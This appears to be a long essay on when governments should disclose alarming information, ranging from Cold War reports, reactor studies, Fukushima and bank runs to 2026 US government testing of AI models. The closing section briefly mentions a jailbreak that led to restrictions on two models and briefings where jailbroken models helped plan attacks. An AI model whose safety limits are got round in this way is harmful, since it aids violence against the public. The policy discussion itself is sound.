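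Eisenhower had reason to be calmer than the committee. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights indicated that the Soviet threat was smaller than the report suggested, according to the History channel. He could not publish the photographs without revealing the flights. Democrats accused him of leaving the country open to attack, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". In 1961, as president, Kennedy received estimates that the gap was a myth, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

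Exposing the report seems to have done little direct harm, since a Soviet general could have guessed that American bombers were vulnerable on the ground. Partial exposure did more harm, because voters heard the warning but not the best evidence against it, which came from U-2 flights. The Soviet military had already tracked the U-2 on radar, so the flights were kept secret mainly from Americans.

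In Eisenhower's defence, publishing the photographs might have forced Soviet leaders to respond to a public humiliation, and the United States could have lost its best source. The photographs also covered only part of the Soviet Union, so they could not rule out missiles elsewhere. The intelligence agencies had predicted a large Soviet force. Full disclosure in 1958 would have shown voters that experts disagreed but might not have ended the scare.

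Americans could not compare the 1957 report with the leak for 15 years. According to *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* (Gwertzman, 1973), a review board overruled the National Security Council and released the report in January 1973. By then the election and the argument about the missile gap were long over.

### Nine substations

In March 2014 The Wall Street Journal disclosed a weakness in the American power grid much more carefully, without naming the critical substations. It reported an analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates long-distance electricity transmission. The commission's staff had concluded that attackers could black out most of the United States by disabling nine of the country's roughly 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day.

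Jon Wellinghoff, then the commission's chairman, had already briefed people at federal agencies, in Congress and at the White House on the analysis after gunmen damaged a substation in California in 2013. Knowing that all these groups had received the information would not have shown an investigator who had talked to the newspaper.

Cheryl LaFleur, the commission's acting head, condemned the newspaper's publication of the information. The Energy Department's inspector general then found that the commission had not properly protected it. Staff should have classified at least one presentation about the grid when they wrote it, and they may have shown it to government and industry officials in unsecured places.

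The disclosure was an information hazard even without the targets' names, because attackers could learn from it that hitting a small number of targets might be enough. But they would still have had to work out which nine to hit, and that was the most dangerous information. No attack on that scale has followed, although this is weak evidence that the disclosure was safe, since few groups could have carried one out.

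Ordinary readers learned that the grid was fragile, which might lead a hospital to buy a generator or a voter to demand stronger protection. They could not judge how the commission's engineers had arrived at nine substations, or whether different assumptions would have given 30. An official could have explained the assumptions without naming any substations. The commission had ordered new standards for protection against physical attacks several days before the news report appeared, so the report did not prompt them.

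### Representative Turner's statement

On 14 February 2024, Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, announced that members of Congress could read about a "serious national security threat". He asked President Biden to declassify everything about it, so that Congress, the administration and America's allies could discuss a response. His committee had voted to let every member of the House read the material in a secure room.

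Turner did not say what the threat was. Within hours, news organisations were citing unnamed people who said it involved Russia, space and nuclear weapons. The next day the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. It said that Russia had not deployed the weapon and that nobody was in immediate danger.

The assumption of independence failed badly in this case. Turner's statement sent reporters looking for anyone in either branch who knew the answer, so everyone with access suddenly faced more pressure to talk. The wider access in the House may have contributed, but many executive officials also knew. Turner himself had publicly asked the president to declassify the information rather than leaking it.

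The administration complained that he had upset its plans. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already arranged to brief congressional leaders the next day, and officials had wanted to raise the weapon with Russia privately before speaking publicly. They also worried about revealing how the United States had obtained the information. If Russia used the news to find and close off an American source, the harm could be serious, and outsiders would probably never learn of it.

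The harm from partial exposure was much easier to repair. For a day, people knew there was a grave threat but not whether it was a missile already in flight or a weapon that might be years away. The White House cleared this up with a few facts about timing. In April, the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution against nuclear weapons in space, and Russia vetoed it. The public discussion Turner had asked for was therefore possible, at least about the general danger. Turner may still have been wrong to force it, since the administration might have reached the same point later without alerting Russia so early.

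### The assessment of the strikes on Iran

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Within days, news organisations reported a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the attack had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months.

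The White House confirmed that the assessment existed but called it wrong. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stressed that it was preliminary and that the analysts had low confidence in it. The next day the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that new intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several important facilities.

In response, the administration moved to limit what it shared with Congress. The agency had posted the assessment on a classified network for legislators shortly before the story appeared, and officials found the timing suspicious. But the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had blamed a "low-level loser in the intelligence community", which would put the leaker in the executive branch. Nobody seems to have shown publicly who leaked it.

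The timing was weak evidence that the leak came from Congress. If 1,000 officials and 535 legislators have a paper and each is equally likely to leak it, the chance that a legislator leaked it is only about 35%. A leak soon after legislators gained access should raise that figure somewhat, but executive officials had also just received the assessment, and reporters were asking everyone the same question.

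Restricting Congress's access also left senators with less information before a vote on whether to limit further military action against Iran. They received a closed briefing on 26 June and voted the next day. With the text, they could have checked for themselves how uncertain the analysts were. The administration could have continued to share the documents and kept a record of who opened each one.

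The leak may have helped Iran a little by showing how American analysts judged the damage, although Iranian engineers could inspect the sites themselves. The public saw only an early estimate that recovery would take a few months and a director's summary that pointed to years but left out the supporting intelligence. Both could be partly right, because Iran might be able to resume some enrichment quickly even if its largest plants needed years of work. Readers could not tell whether the two agencies disagreed about the facts or were answering different questions.

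People who leak an assessment for political reasons usually choose the part that helps their side, and officials who reply often do the same. An agency can prepare by finishing the public version before it sends out the secret one. If the laboratory paper's one-in-twenty figure then appeared in a newspaper, officials could publish the rest of the judgement the same day.

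## Whether alarming official information causes panic

Officials may hesitate to release a public version of an assessment, even when it is ready, because they fear how people will react. Public alarm is not a legal reason to classify a paper in the United States, but fear of it helped keep two assessments of reactor accidents from the public, one in the United States in 1965 and one in Japan in 2011.

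### A reactor study and its missing update

In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson asked the Atomic Energy Commission how much damage a runaway reactor could do. Congress was considering whether the government should insure the owners of nuclear plants, because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a large accident. The commission gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). The scientists delivered the report, known as WASH-740, in March 1957, and warned that it was hardly more than a list of the important factors and a rough estimate of the results.

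In the worst case considered by WASH-740, a 1957 US government study of reactor accidents, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage. The study's guess was that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year for each reactor (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

The commission published the study, and nobody panicked. Congress passed the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act, with little debate, although its $560 million of public and private cover was less than a tenth of the worst-case damage. The political harm came later, and Time magazine judged in the 1970s that the study had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power than any critic's argument.

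In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, casually asked the commission to update the 1957 study before Congress decided whether to renew the insurance. Some officials expected better results because engineers had learned a lot in seven years, but reactors had also grown. The earlier study had assumed a plant producing at most 200 megawatts of electricity, while Brookhaven now assumed 1,000. If the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole in it, the accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause as much as $17 billion in damage. One estimate was as high as 45,000 deaths. The scientists soon decided to leave such figures out because they were so uncertain and would provoke a highly emotional reaction.

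The commission hoped that a low probability would make the results less frightening. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined about 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year. This matches a simple calculation. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%, or one in 500. The figure is therefore an upper limit based on a short operating record, and the true chance could have been far lower. But it was not reassuring, because at that rate a country with 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year, as Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A second estimate, which relied on expert judgement, was so low that the commission's own staff thought it useless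 too.

### What the commission told Congress

The commission needed a frightening worst case to justify renewing the insurance, but it feared that opponents of nuclear power would use the same worst case against it. Residents were already fighting plans for reactors near their homes, and the coal industry wanted to end subsidies for nuclear power. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that promoted reactors, predicted that opponents would ignore anything the commission said about how unlikely such an accident was.

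Clifford Beck, who led the commission's side of the work, proposed a short report without numbers, followed some months later by a detailed technical one. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the nuclear industry's trade association, whose chairman wanted the commission to send Congress only a brief statement. One commissioner, John Palfrey, initially objected. The commission was considering reactors in cities while asking the government to insure them. Palfrey said this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to bear.

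On 18 June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that a major accident was now less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. This was accurate, but the letter included none of Brookhaven's new figures. Holifield had approved a draft. Congress then voted by a large majority to extend the insurance for ten years, without knowing that it would cover only about a thirtieth of the damage in the new worst case.

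The commission also hid the study's existence. One commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention it. When David Pesonen, a campaigner who had helped stop a reactor in California, asked Palfrey for the study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". That was true only in that nobody had written a final version. In a magazine article that October, Pesonen accused the commission of suppressing the study.

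The commission released the update in 1973. It had refused Senator Mike Gravel's request for it, though it promised him an entirely new study. Then Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the commissioners decided they had no choice but to release it. They sent Norman Rasmussen, the engineer in charge of the new study, to counter the bad publicity. He told the Joint Committee that the 1957 worst case was "far from reality".

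Rasmussen's draft, published in 1974, put the likely consequences of an accident much lower, but it put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 a year for each reactor, far higher than the one in a million the commission had long assumed. Small leaks and human error turned out to matter more than the spectacular failures engineers had worried about. Wellock credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. An open argument in 1965 might have started this work sooner, though the methods and data were still immature.

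Walker thinks the commission's fear was understandable but calls its decision "inept as well as ill-advised". The commission feared opposition, which is a form of alarm, but nobody there seems to have expected people near reactors to flee. Szawlewicz was right that readers often remember a death toll and forget its probability. But the commission had no reliable probability to give them, and a voter deciding whether to accept a reactor nearby would also have wanted to know that the probability was uncertain.

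### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave Prime Minister Naoto Kan a worst-case scenario Kan had requested. The Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke reports worst scenario* (2012) reports that, under this scenario, people might have to leave areas up to 170 kilometres from the plant permanently. The government might also have to help people who chose to move from areas up to 250 kilometres away, including central Tokyo. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News put the number who might have had to leave at tens of millions.

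Kan's office showed the paper to a few senior officials and then kept it secret. According to The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012), officials treated it as Kondo's personal document until the end of December so that they could deny it existed. Common Dreams' *Japanese govt kept secret worst case scenario post Fukushima* (2012) reports that government sources told the news agency Kyodo the contents were "so shocking". Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the accident, said in January 2012 that experts had promised there would be enough time to evacuate even in the worst case, and that he had not wanted to cause needless anxiety.

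Kondo gave a better defence in The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), where he called the scenario "total fiction", written to help the government work out how to stop the crisis from getting worse. Planners need to be able to imagine extreme events without the public mistaking them for forecasts.

But an independent inquiry found that Kan's staff kept telling the public the situation was under control while his advisers discussed a worst case in which tens of millions of people left Tokyo, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Officials feared evacuation of Tokyo after 2011 tsunami*. A parent in Tokyo deciding whether to send her children to their grandparents for a fortnight could reasonably have used the advisers' view. What officials believed at each point is hard to reconstruct because a task force that Kan chaired kept no records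 of its meetings, as Quintana notes in the Asia-Pacific Journal.

The delay in publishing fallout forecasts did more direct harm than the secrecy about Tokyo. Japan's SPEEDI computer system predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material. Its operators did not know how much was escaping, so they assumed a standard rate of release, and their maps could show the direction of the fallout but not the dose people would receive. The government published the first map on 23 March and most of the others in late April and May. Hosono admitted that officials had feared panic.

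Thousands of people from the town of Namie had taken refuge north-west of the plant, and on 15 March the wind carried some of the heaviest fallout in that direction.

Two official inquiries reported in 2012 and disagreed about how much the maps would have helped. The government's investigation committee concluded that even a rough direction would have let towns choose better routes and times for leaving. The Japanese parliament's commission thought the forecasts were too uncertain to guide the first evacuation orders, but it strongly criticised the government for informing people so slowly. When officials ordered the first evacuation, within three kilometres of the plant, only about a fifth of the host town's residents knew there had been an accident. Many people left with almost nothing, expecting to be back soon. Some moved several times, and some moved to places with more radiation than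 the ones they had left. The government took more than a month to evacuate some badly contaminated areas.

The extra radiation probably made few people ill, if any. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to exposure. Moving people was more dangerous. The parliamentary commission counted at least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes who died in March in connection with the evacuation. Those deaths suggest that warnings can do harm, but they followed from a badly prepared official order, and earlier information might have given hospitals time to find beds and ambulances.

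Tokyo also provides limited evidence of how people respond to bad news. On 23 March the city announced that radioactive iodine in its tap water exceeded the limit for babies. Shops quickly sold out of bottled water, and the city handed out 240,000 bottles to families with infants. Several foreign governments had already told their citizens to consider leaving the capital. Some people left, but there was no mass flight.

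### What researchers have seen people do

Sociologists have studied panic in disasters since the early Cold War, when American officials wanted to know how civilians would behave under nuclear attack. Enrico Quarantelli interviewed survivors for a University of Chicago project and, in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore their ties to others. He found that it was rare and usually brief, and that it happened when people thought they might soon be trapped, felt powerless and believed nobody would help them.

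Under his first condition, people run if they see a way out that may be about to close. They tend not to run if they think there is no way out, as with miners behind a rockfall.

Later research mostly supports Quarantelli. In 1977 a fire killed 165 people at a nightclub in Kentucky. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements to the police and found that people generally kept helping their friends and relatives, and often strangers, until the last moments. On 11 September 2001 almost everyone below the floors where the aircraft hit the World Trade Center got out. Survivors described people queuing on the stairs and carrying colleagues who could not walk.

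Lee Clarke, the sociologist who had said at the Denver meeting that he would want to know about an asteroid, took the argument further with his colleague Caron Chess in *Elites and Panic* (2008). They used several cases, including their research on the 2001 anthrax letters, to distinguish three ways in which people in power are involved with panic: they fear that the public will panic and so withhold information, they can cause panic, and they can panic themselves.

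New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is a frequently cited example of officials overreacting. The mayor ordered police officers to stop rescuing people and go after looters while the press was reporting violence that later proved greatly exaggerated. The order delayed the rescue of people who were waiting on their roofs and had not panicked.

This research corrects a common mistake, but it has limits. Its definition of panic is narrow. A person who calmly buys the last six boxes of a drug has not lost self-control, so a sociologist might not call the purchase panic, but the next customer still goes without. Researchers also have to rely on survivors' accounts, and survivors may remember their own behavior as better than it was. Nearly all the disasters they studied were local, so people could expect help from the next town.

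People can also overreact without losing control. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left their homes, according to a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most drove to stay with relatives, and the roads could handle the traffic. Many gave confusing official information as one of their reasons for leaving, which suggests that fewer would have left if the warning had been clearer.

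### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter immediately and said it was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. North Korea had been testing long-range missiles, so the alert was easy to believe, and many people thought they had perhaps 15 minutes to live.

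People rang their families to say goodbye. They sat in bathtubs and cupboards with their children, and some drove too fast to reach relatives. Many turned on the television or looked online to find out if the alert was real. Many people did very little, often because they didn't know what they were supposed to do. One man had a heart attack soon after saying goodbye to his children. Thousands called the emergency number, and many could not get through. There was no looting or mass flight, though people had nowhere obvious to go.

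Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared Twitter messages from before and after the correction. During the alert, people mostly passed on the warning, tried to check it and said how frightened they were. Afterwards, they complained that they had not known how to protect themselves and said they no longer trusted the authorities. The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver found in *This Is Not a Drill* that signs of anxiety in people's messages rose during the alert and stayed higher for at least two days among some users.

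The false alarm in Hawaii caused a lot of distress but not much harmful behaviour among people who believed they were about to die. It is the closest thing to a test of Sommer's claim that a warning does only harm when nobody can act on it, but it is not a close match. People in Hawaii could take shelter, which helps at some distance from a nuclear explosion, and they had no time to stop going to work or to empty the shops. A false alarm also differs from a true assessment because part of the anger afterwards was about the mistake.

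### An asteroid in the news

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, and it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, and the international warning network issued a public notice. NASA and the European Space Agency kept publishing new figures as astronomers refined the orbit. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week.

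The rise was a normal result of better measurement, although it looked ominous. The asteroid's path had not changed. Early observations leave a long stretch of space through which the asteroid might pass. Suppose that stretch is a million kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the stretch to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the stretch no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to nearly zero.

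Astronomers explained this repeatedly, and newspapers reported the number every few days. People made jokes about it. Nobody seems to have fled the countries under the possible impact zone, which ran from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. Publication also helped reduce the uncertainty, because astronomers at observatories in several countries could see why the object deserved their time.

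The calm is weak evidence of how people would react to worse news. The asteroid had at least a 97% chance of missing, the possible impact was nearly eight years away, and governments could have tried to deflect it or moved people out of the way. If an impact on Mumbai had become certain, many people would have moved, with good reason.

### The banks named in 1932

The strongest evidence that true official information can cause harm comes from banking. In early 1932, when hundreds of American banks were failing, Congress set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to lend to those that might survive. The corporation at first kept the borrowers' names secret. In July Congress required monthly reports on new loans. Senate leaders said the clerks of both chambers would keep these reports confidential, but the House, under Speaker John Nance Garner, made them public, and newspapers printed the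 names from August.

Depositors reasoned that a bank that had needed help might fail, and withdrew their money. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018), the economist Sriya Anbil compared banks whose names were published with banks that had also borrowed but were not named. The named banks lost about 5–7% more of their deposits. This is a good comparison because both groups had needed a loan and differed mainly in whether the public knew.

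A second harm, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), was that banks became afraid to borrow, so the corporation could no longer help as much. A bank that might have survived with a loan could fail because it was afraid to ask for one.

A supporter of publication could answer that depositors had a right to know. If a bank is going to fail anyway, secrecy lets well-connected customers withdraw their money first and leaves the loss to everyone else. That is a fair point about banks that are certain to fail, but it doesn't apply to a bank that would have survived if depositors had left their money alone.

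### Why it pays to leave early

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how this can happen in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In a simple version of their argument, a bank has 100 depositors, each with $100, and has lent the money out. If it can wait for the loans to come due, it will have $11,000, enough to pay everyone $110. If it has to sell all the loans today, it will get only $7,000.

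If everyone waits, each person gets $110. If everyone rushes to the bank, the first 70 get their $100 and the other 30 get nothing. Suppose n people withdraw now. The bank must sell n/70 of its loans to pay them, so each person who waits ends up with

11,000 × (1 − n/70) / (100 − n)

This comes to about $100.34 if 17 people withdraw and $99.65 if 18 do. So a depositor should keep her money in the bank if she expects 17 or fewer others to withdraw. If she expects 18 or more to withdraw, she should too, even if she believes the bank is well run.

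Each depositor learned from the list in the newspaper that the bank had borrowed, and that every other depositor could read the same list. That shared knowledge distinguishes publication from a rumour or a private warning. The average loss of 5–7% would not have made the imaginary bank fail, but some real banks must have lost much more than the average, and many had a smaller margin.

The same thing can happen much faster today. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. The statement was true, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the 10th. Well over 90% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit.

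Shortages work in a similar way. In September 2021 ITV News reported that BP had told the British government it might have to restrict fuel deliveries because it lacked drivers. Ministers said there was plenty of fuel, but drivers who expected others to fill their tanks had good reason to fill their own, and within days many filling stations were empty. The information had leaked from a confidential meeting, so keeping the audience small did not prevent the rush.

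### When disclosure is dangerous

A warning is likely to set off a harmful rush only if three conditions hold. Waiting must become worse as more people act, as it does when people rush to withdraw bank deposits or buy fuel. The news must also lead people to expect that enough others will act, which is more likely if everyone hears it at once and the danger seems close. Finally, the rush must destroy something valuable. Little is lost if people in Tokyo buy bottled water a day early, provided the city can still supply babies, but a run that breaks a sound bank may leave a whole town without credit.

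Most dangers fail the first test. One person's leaving town does not make radiation stronger or an asteroid faster. It puts others at greater risk only if they all need the same scarce thing.

| News | Does waiting get worse if others act first? | What would reduce the rush |
|---|---|---|
| A named bank is weak | Yes, it may run out of cash | Insurance for deposits |
| Masks or fuel may run short | Yes, the shops may be empty | Public stocks and rationing |
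| Fallout is drifting towards a town | Only if the roads jam | Telling districts when to leave and by which road |
| An asteroid may hit in eight years | Hardly, though houses in the zone may lose value | Time, and regular updates |
| A distant forest may start to collapse in the 2030s | Not at first, but perhaps later if countries stop exporting food | Food reserves |

Sommer weighed the lives a warning could save against the harm it could do, including the risk of such a rush. He treated that harm as fixed by how the public behaves, but officials can change it.

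In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed all the banks in the United States for several days, explained on the radio how banking worked, and reopened the ones that inspectors thought were sound. People brought back much of the cash they had hidden at home. Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and small depositors who know that the government will cover their losses have little reason to withdraw their money, even if they read that their bank is in trouble. The Federal Reserve now publishes the names of banks that use its main emergency lending facility, but only about two years after they borrow.

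That delay is a sensible compromise for banks, because the names are much less likely to cause a run by the time they are published, and the public can still check whom the Federal Reserve helped. The same delay would not suit a fallout map, which is useless after two days.

The laboratory paper falls somewhere in between. If officials announced a one in twenty chance of a pandemic, people might well buy up masks and antiviral drugs, and some hospitals could run out. The government would therefore have a reason to buy stocks and prepare a limit on purchases before the announcement, and to start buying early in case somebody leaked the figure before the stocks were ready.

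### A catastrophe with no remedy

None of these cases involves a disaster that everyone knows is coming and nobody can stop. Quarantelli's miners are a little encouraging, since they suggest that people who see no exit are less likely to trample one another. But the miners were small groups of men who knew each other and still hoped for rescue. A whole country with six months to live could respond badly in ways other than a stampede.

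The most likely problem is that people would stop working. A nurse might be willing to spend her last months on the ward if the other nurses came in too, the buses ran and the shops had food. If she expected most of the other nurses to stay at home, she might as well stay with her own family. Bank runs also happen because people act on what they expect others to do, but deposit insurance, which helps prevent them, has no obvious equivalent here. People could die of hunger or untreated illness long before the disaster arrived.

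Thucydides, who caught the disease himself, wrote that during the plague in Athens in 430 BC, people who expected to die soon spent their money on pleasure and stopped fearing the law, because they did not think they would live to stand trial. But he also described people who visited sick friends and died as a result, and Athens kept fighting a war for another quarter of a century.

How people react would depend heavily on how much warning they had. With a few minutes, as in Hawaii, society has no time to break down. With several decades, people would probably live much as they do now, and some would look for a remedy. A warning of a few months or a year seems the most dangerous, and astronomers might have roughly that much notice of a large comet. Sommer's fear is worth taking seriously here, and the research on fires and hurricanes can't refute it, because nobody has studied a case of this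 kind.

Secrecy would probably fail in the comet case, though, because astronomers in many countries share their observations, and any of them could calculate the orbit. People would then hear the news from strangers on the internet while their government denied it or said nothing, and nobody with authority would be asking the nurses to come to work or arranging to feed them.

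## Who is told the results of government tests of AI models

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can measure what its unreleased models can do, so a government that tests a model may be the only outsider that knows. The US government has been planning such tests since June 2026, and officials, legislators and campaigners have argued since then about who may see how the tests work.

### What the order sets up

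President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and to design a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models.

A model that passes the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the choice of threshold to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser.

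A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered by the order. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. The company and the government choose those partners together. The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, not with public release as news reports often suggest, so the public may wait longer. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

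The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could be very good at helping someone design a pathogen and still fall below the threshold.

The order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention sharing them with Congress. A company may therefore learn how the government rates its model before any legislator does.

### What is public and what is not

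On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in court. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies met in Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the current draft, so it is unclear whether the text was final.

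| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | It measures cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered | The tasks, the threshold and the results |
| Review before release | It is voluntary, and the government gets access for up to 30 days | The text of the framework |
| Companies taking part | News reports named several that came to the August meeting | An official list |
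| Trusted partners | They get early access to covered models | Their names and how officials choose them |
| Legal authority | The order refers generally to the Constitution and US law | Any specific statute for the review |
| GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws | A press release announced it in July | The participants and their terms |

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). As with Thompson's unmarked police cars, people could debate the rules for a test without seeing the questions.

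Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* adds that the tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to remove the classified parts. If the framework is still changing, officials could publish it as a draft and ask for comments, as American agencies often do with new regulations.

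Groups with very different politics called for publication. Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

### Two models withdrawn in June

The government restricted two models before the benchmark and the framework were due. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on an export-control power that, according to Protect Democracy, no one had used to control access to an AI model before. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

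The department cited a national security concern without saying what it was. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators wrote that the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private. On 26 June some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. OpenAI also limited access to a new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration.

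The department may have had a good reason to say nothing at first. If someone had found a way to make a powerful model break into computers on request, describing the method could have helped others use it. But Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to improve security before the models returned. Once a flaw is fixed, officials can describe it in general terms with little risk and explain why it justified cutting off every foreign user.

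The silence also had drawbacks. The five senators wrote that if hospitals, banks or allied governments can't predict when an American model will disappear, they may choose Chinese models instead. They pointed out that the shares of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June order. That is weak evidence, since the shares could have risen for other reasons, but a customer would understandably want a supplier whose models don't disappear without explanation.

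### What legislators have heard

Before the order, Congress had heard about the new models' capabilities mostly from the companies. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws.

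At a briefing, committee members also saw how jailbroken models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary". SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes a separate roundtable where Representative Eli Crane asked whether Americans might be "engineering our own destruction".

On 13 May Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, could not attend, and neither could the chairman or the senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing as well.

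Demonstrations are useful for legislators who have never seen a model find a software flaw, but they are a poor substitute for test results. A presenter will pick a task that the model nearly always completes, so the audience learns that the model can do it, but not how often it fails at harder tasks or whether a rival's model does better. It is also hard to guess which way companies would slant their account, because they want to sell a powerful product to the government but may also want to avoid strict regulation.

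On 3 August Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly put nine questions to the administration. They asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous, which officials decide, and under what law. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, how a company could appeal, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

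The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have suited the subject, because most of the questions are about rules and powers, which officials could explain in public. Only a few, such as what made one flaw serious, might need the annex.

All five senators were Democrats, and their letter was partly political criticism. But *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, identifies him as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which makes him one of the Gang of Eight. If a member of that group had to ask in a public letter which agencies make the decisions, he was probably not getting the answer through confidential channels. He may also have known some of the answers and wanted the administration to give them on the record.

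No reply seems to be public. By 6 October the framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### The briefing Schumer asked for

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

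There was a precedent in July 2023, when Schumer, then majority leader, invited all 100 senators to the first classified briefing on AI and national security. Fox News' *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* lists the director of national intelligence and the deputy defence secretary among the speakers. By 2026 Schumer was minority leader and depended on the administration's cooperation. There seems to be no public record that the briefing he demanded in September took place. The administration could have held one without announcing it, although senators usually mention such meetings.

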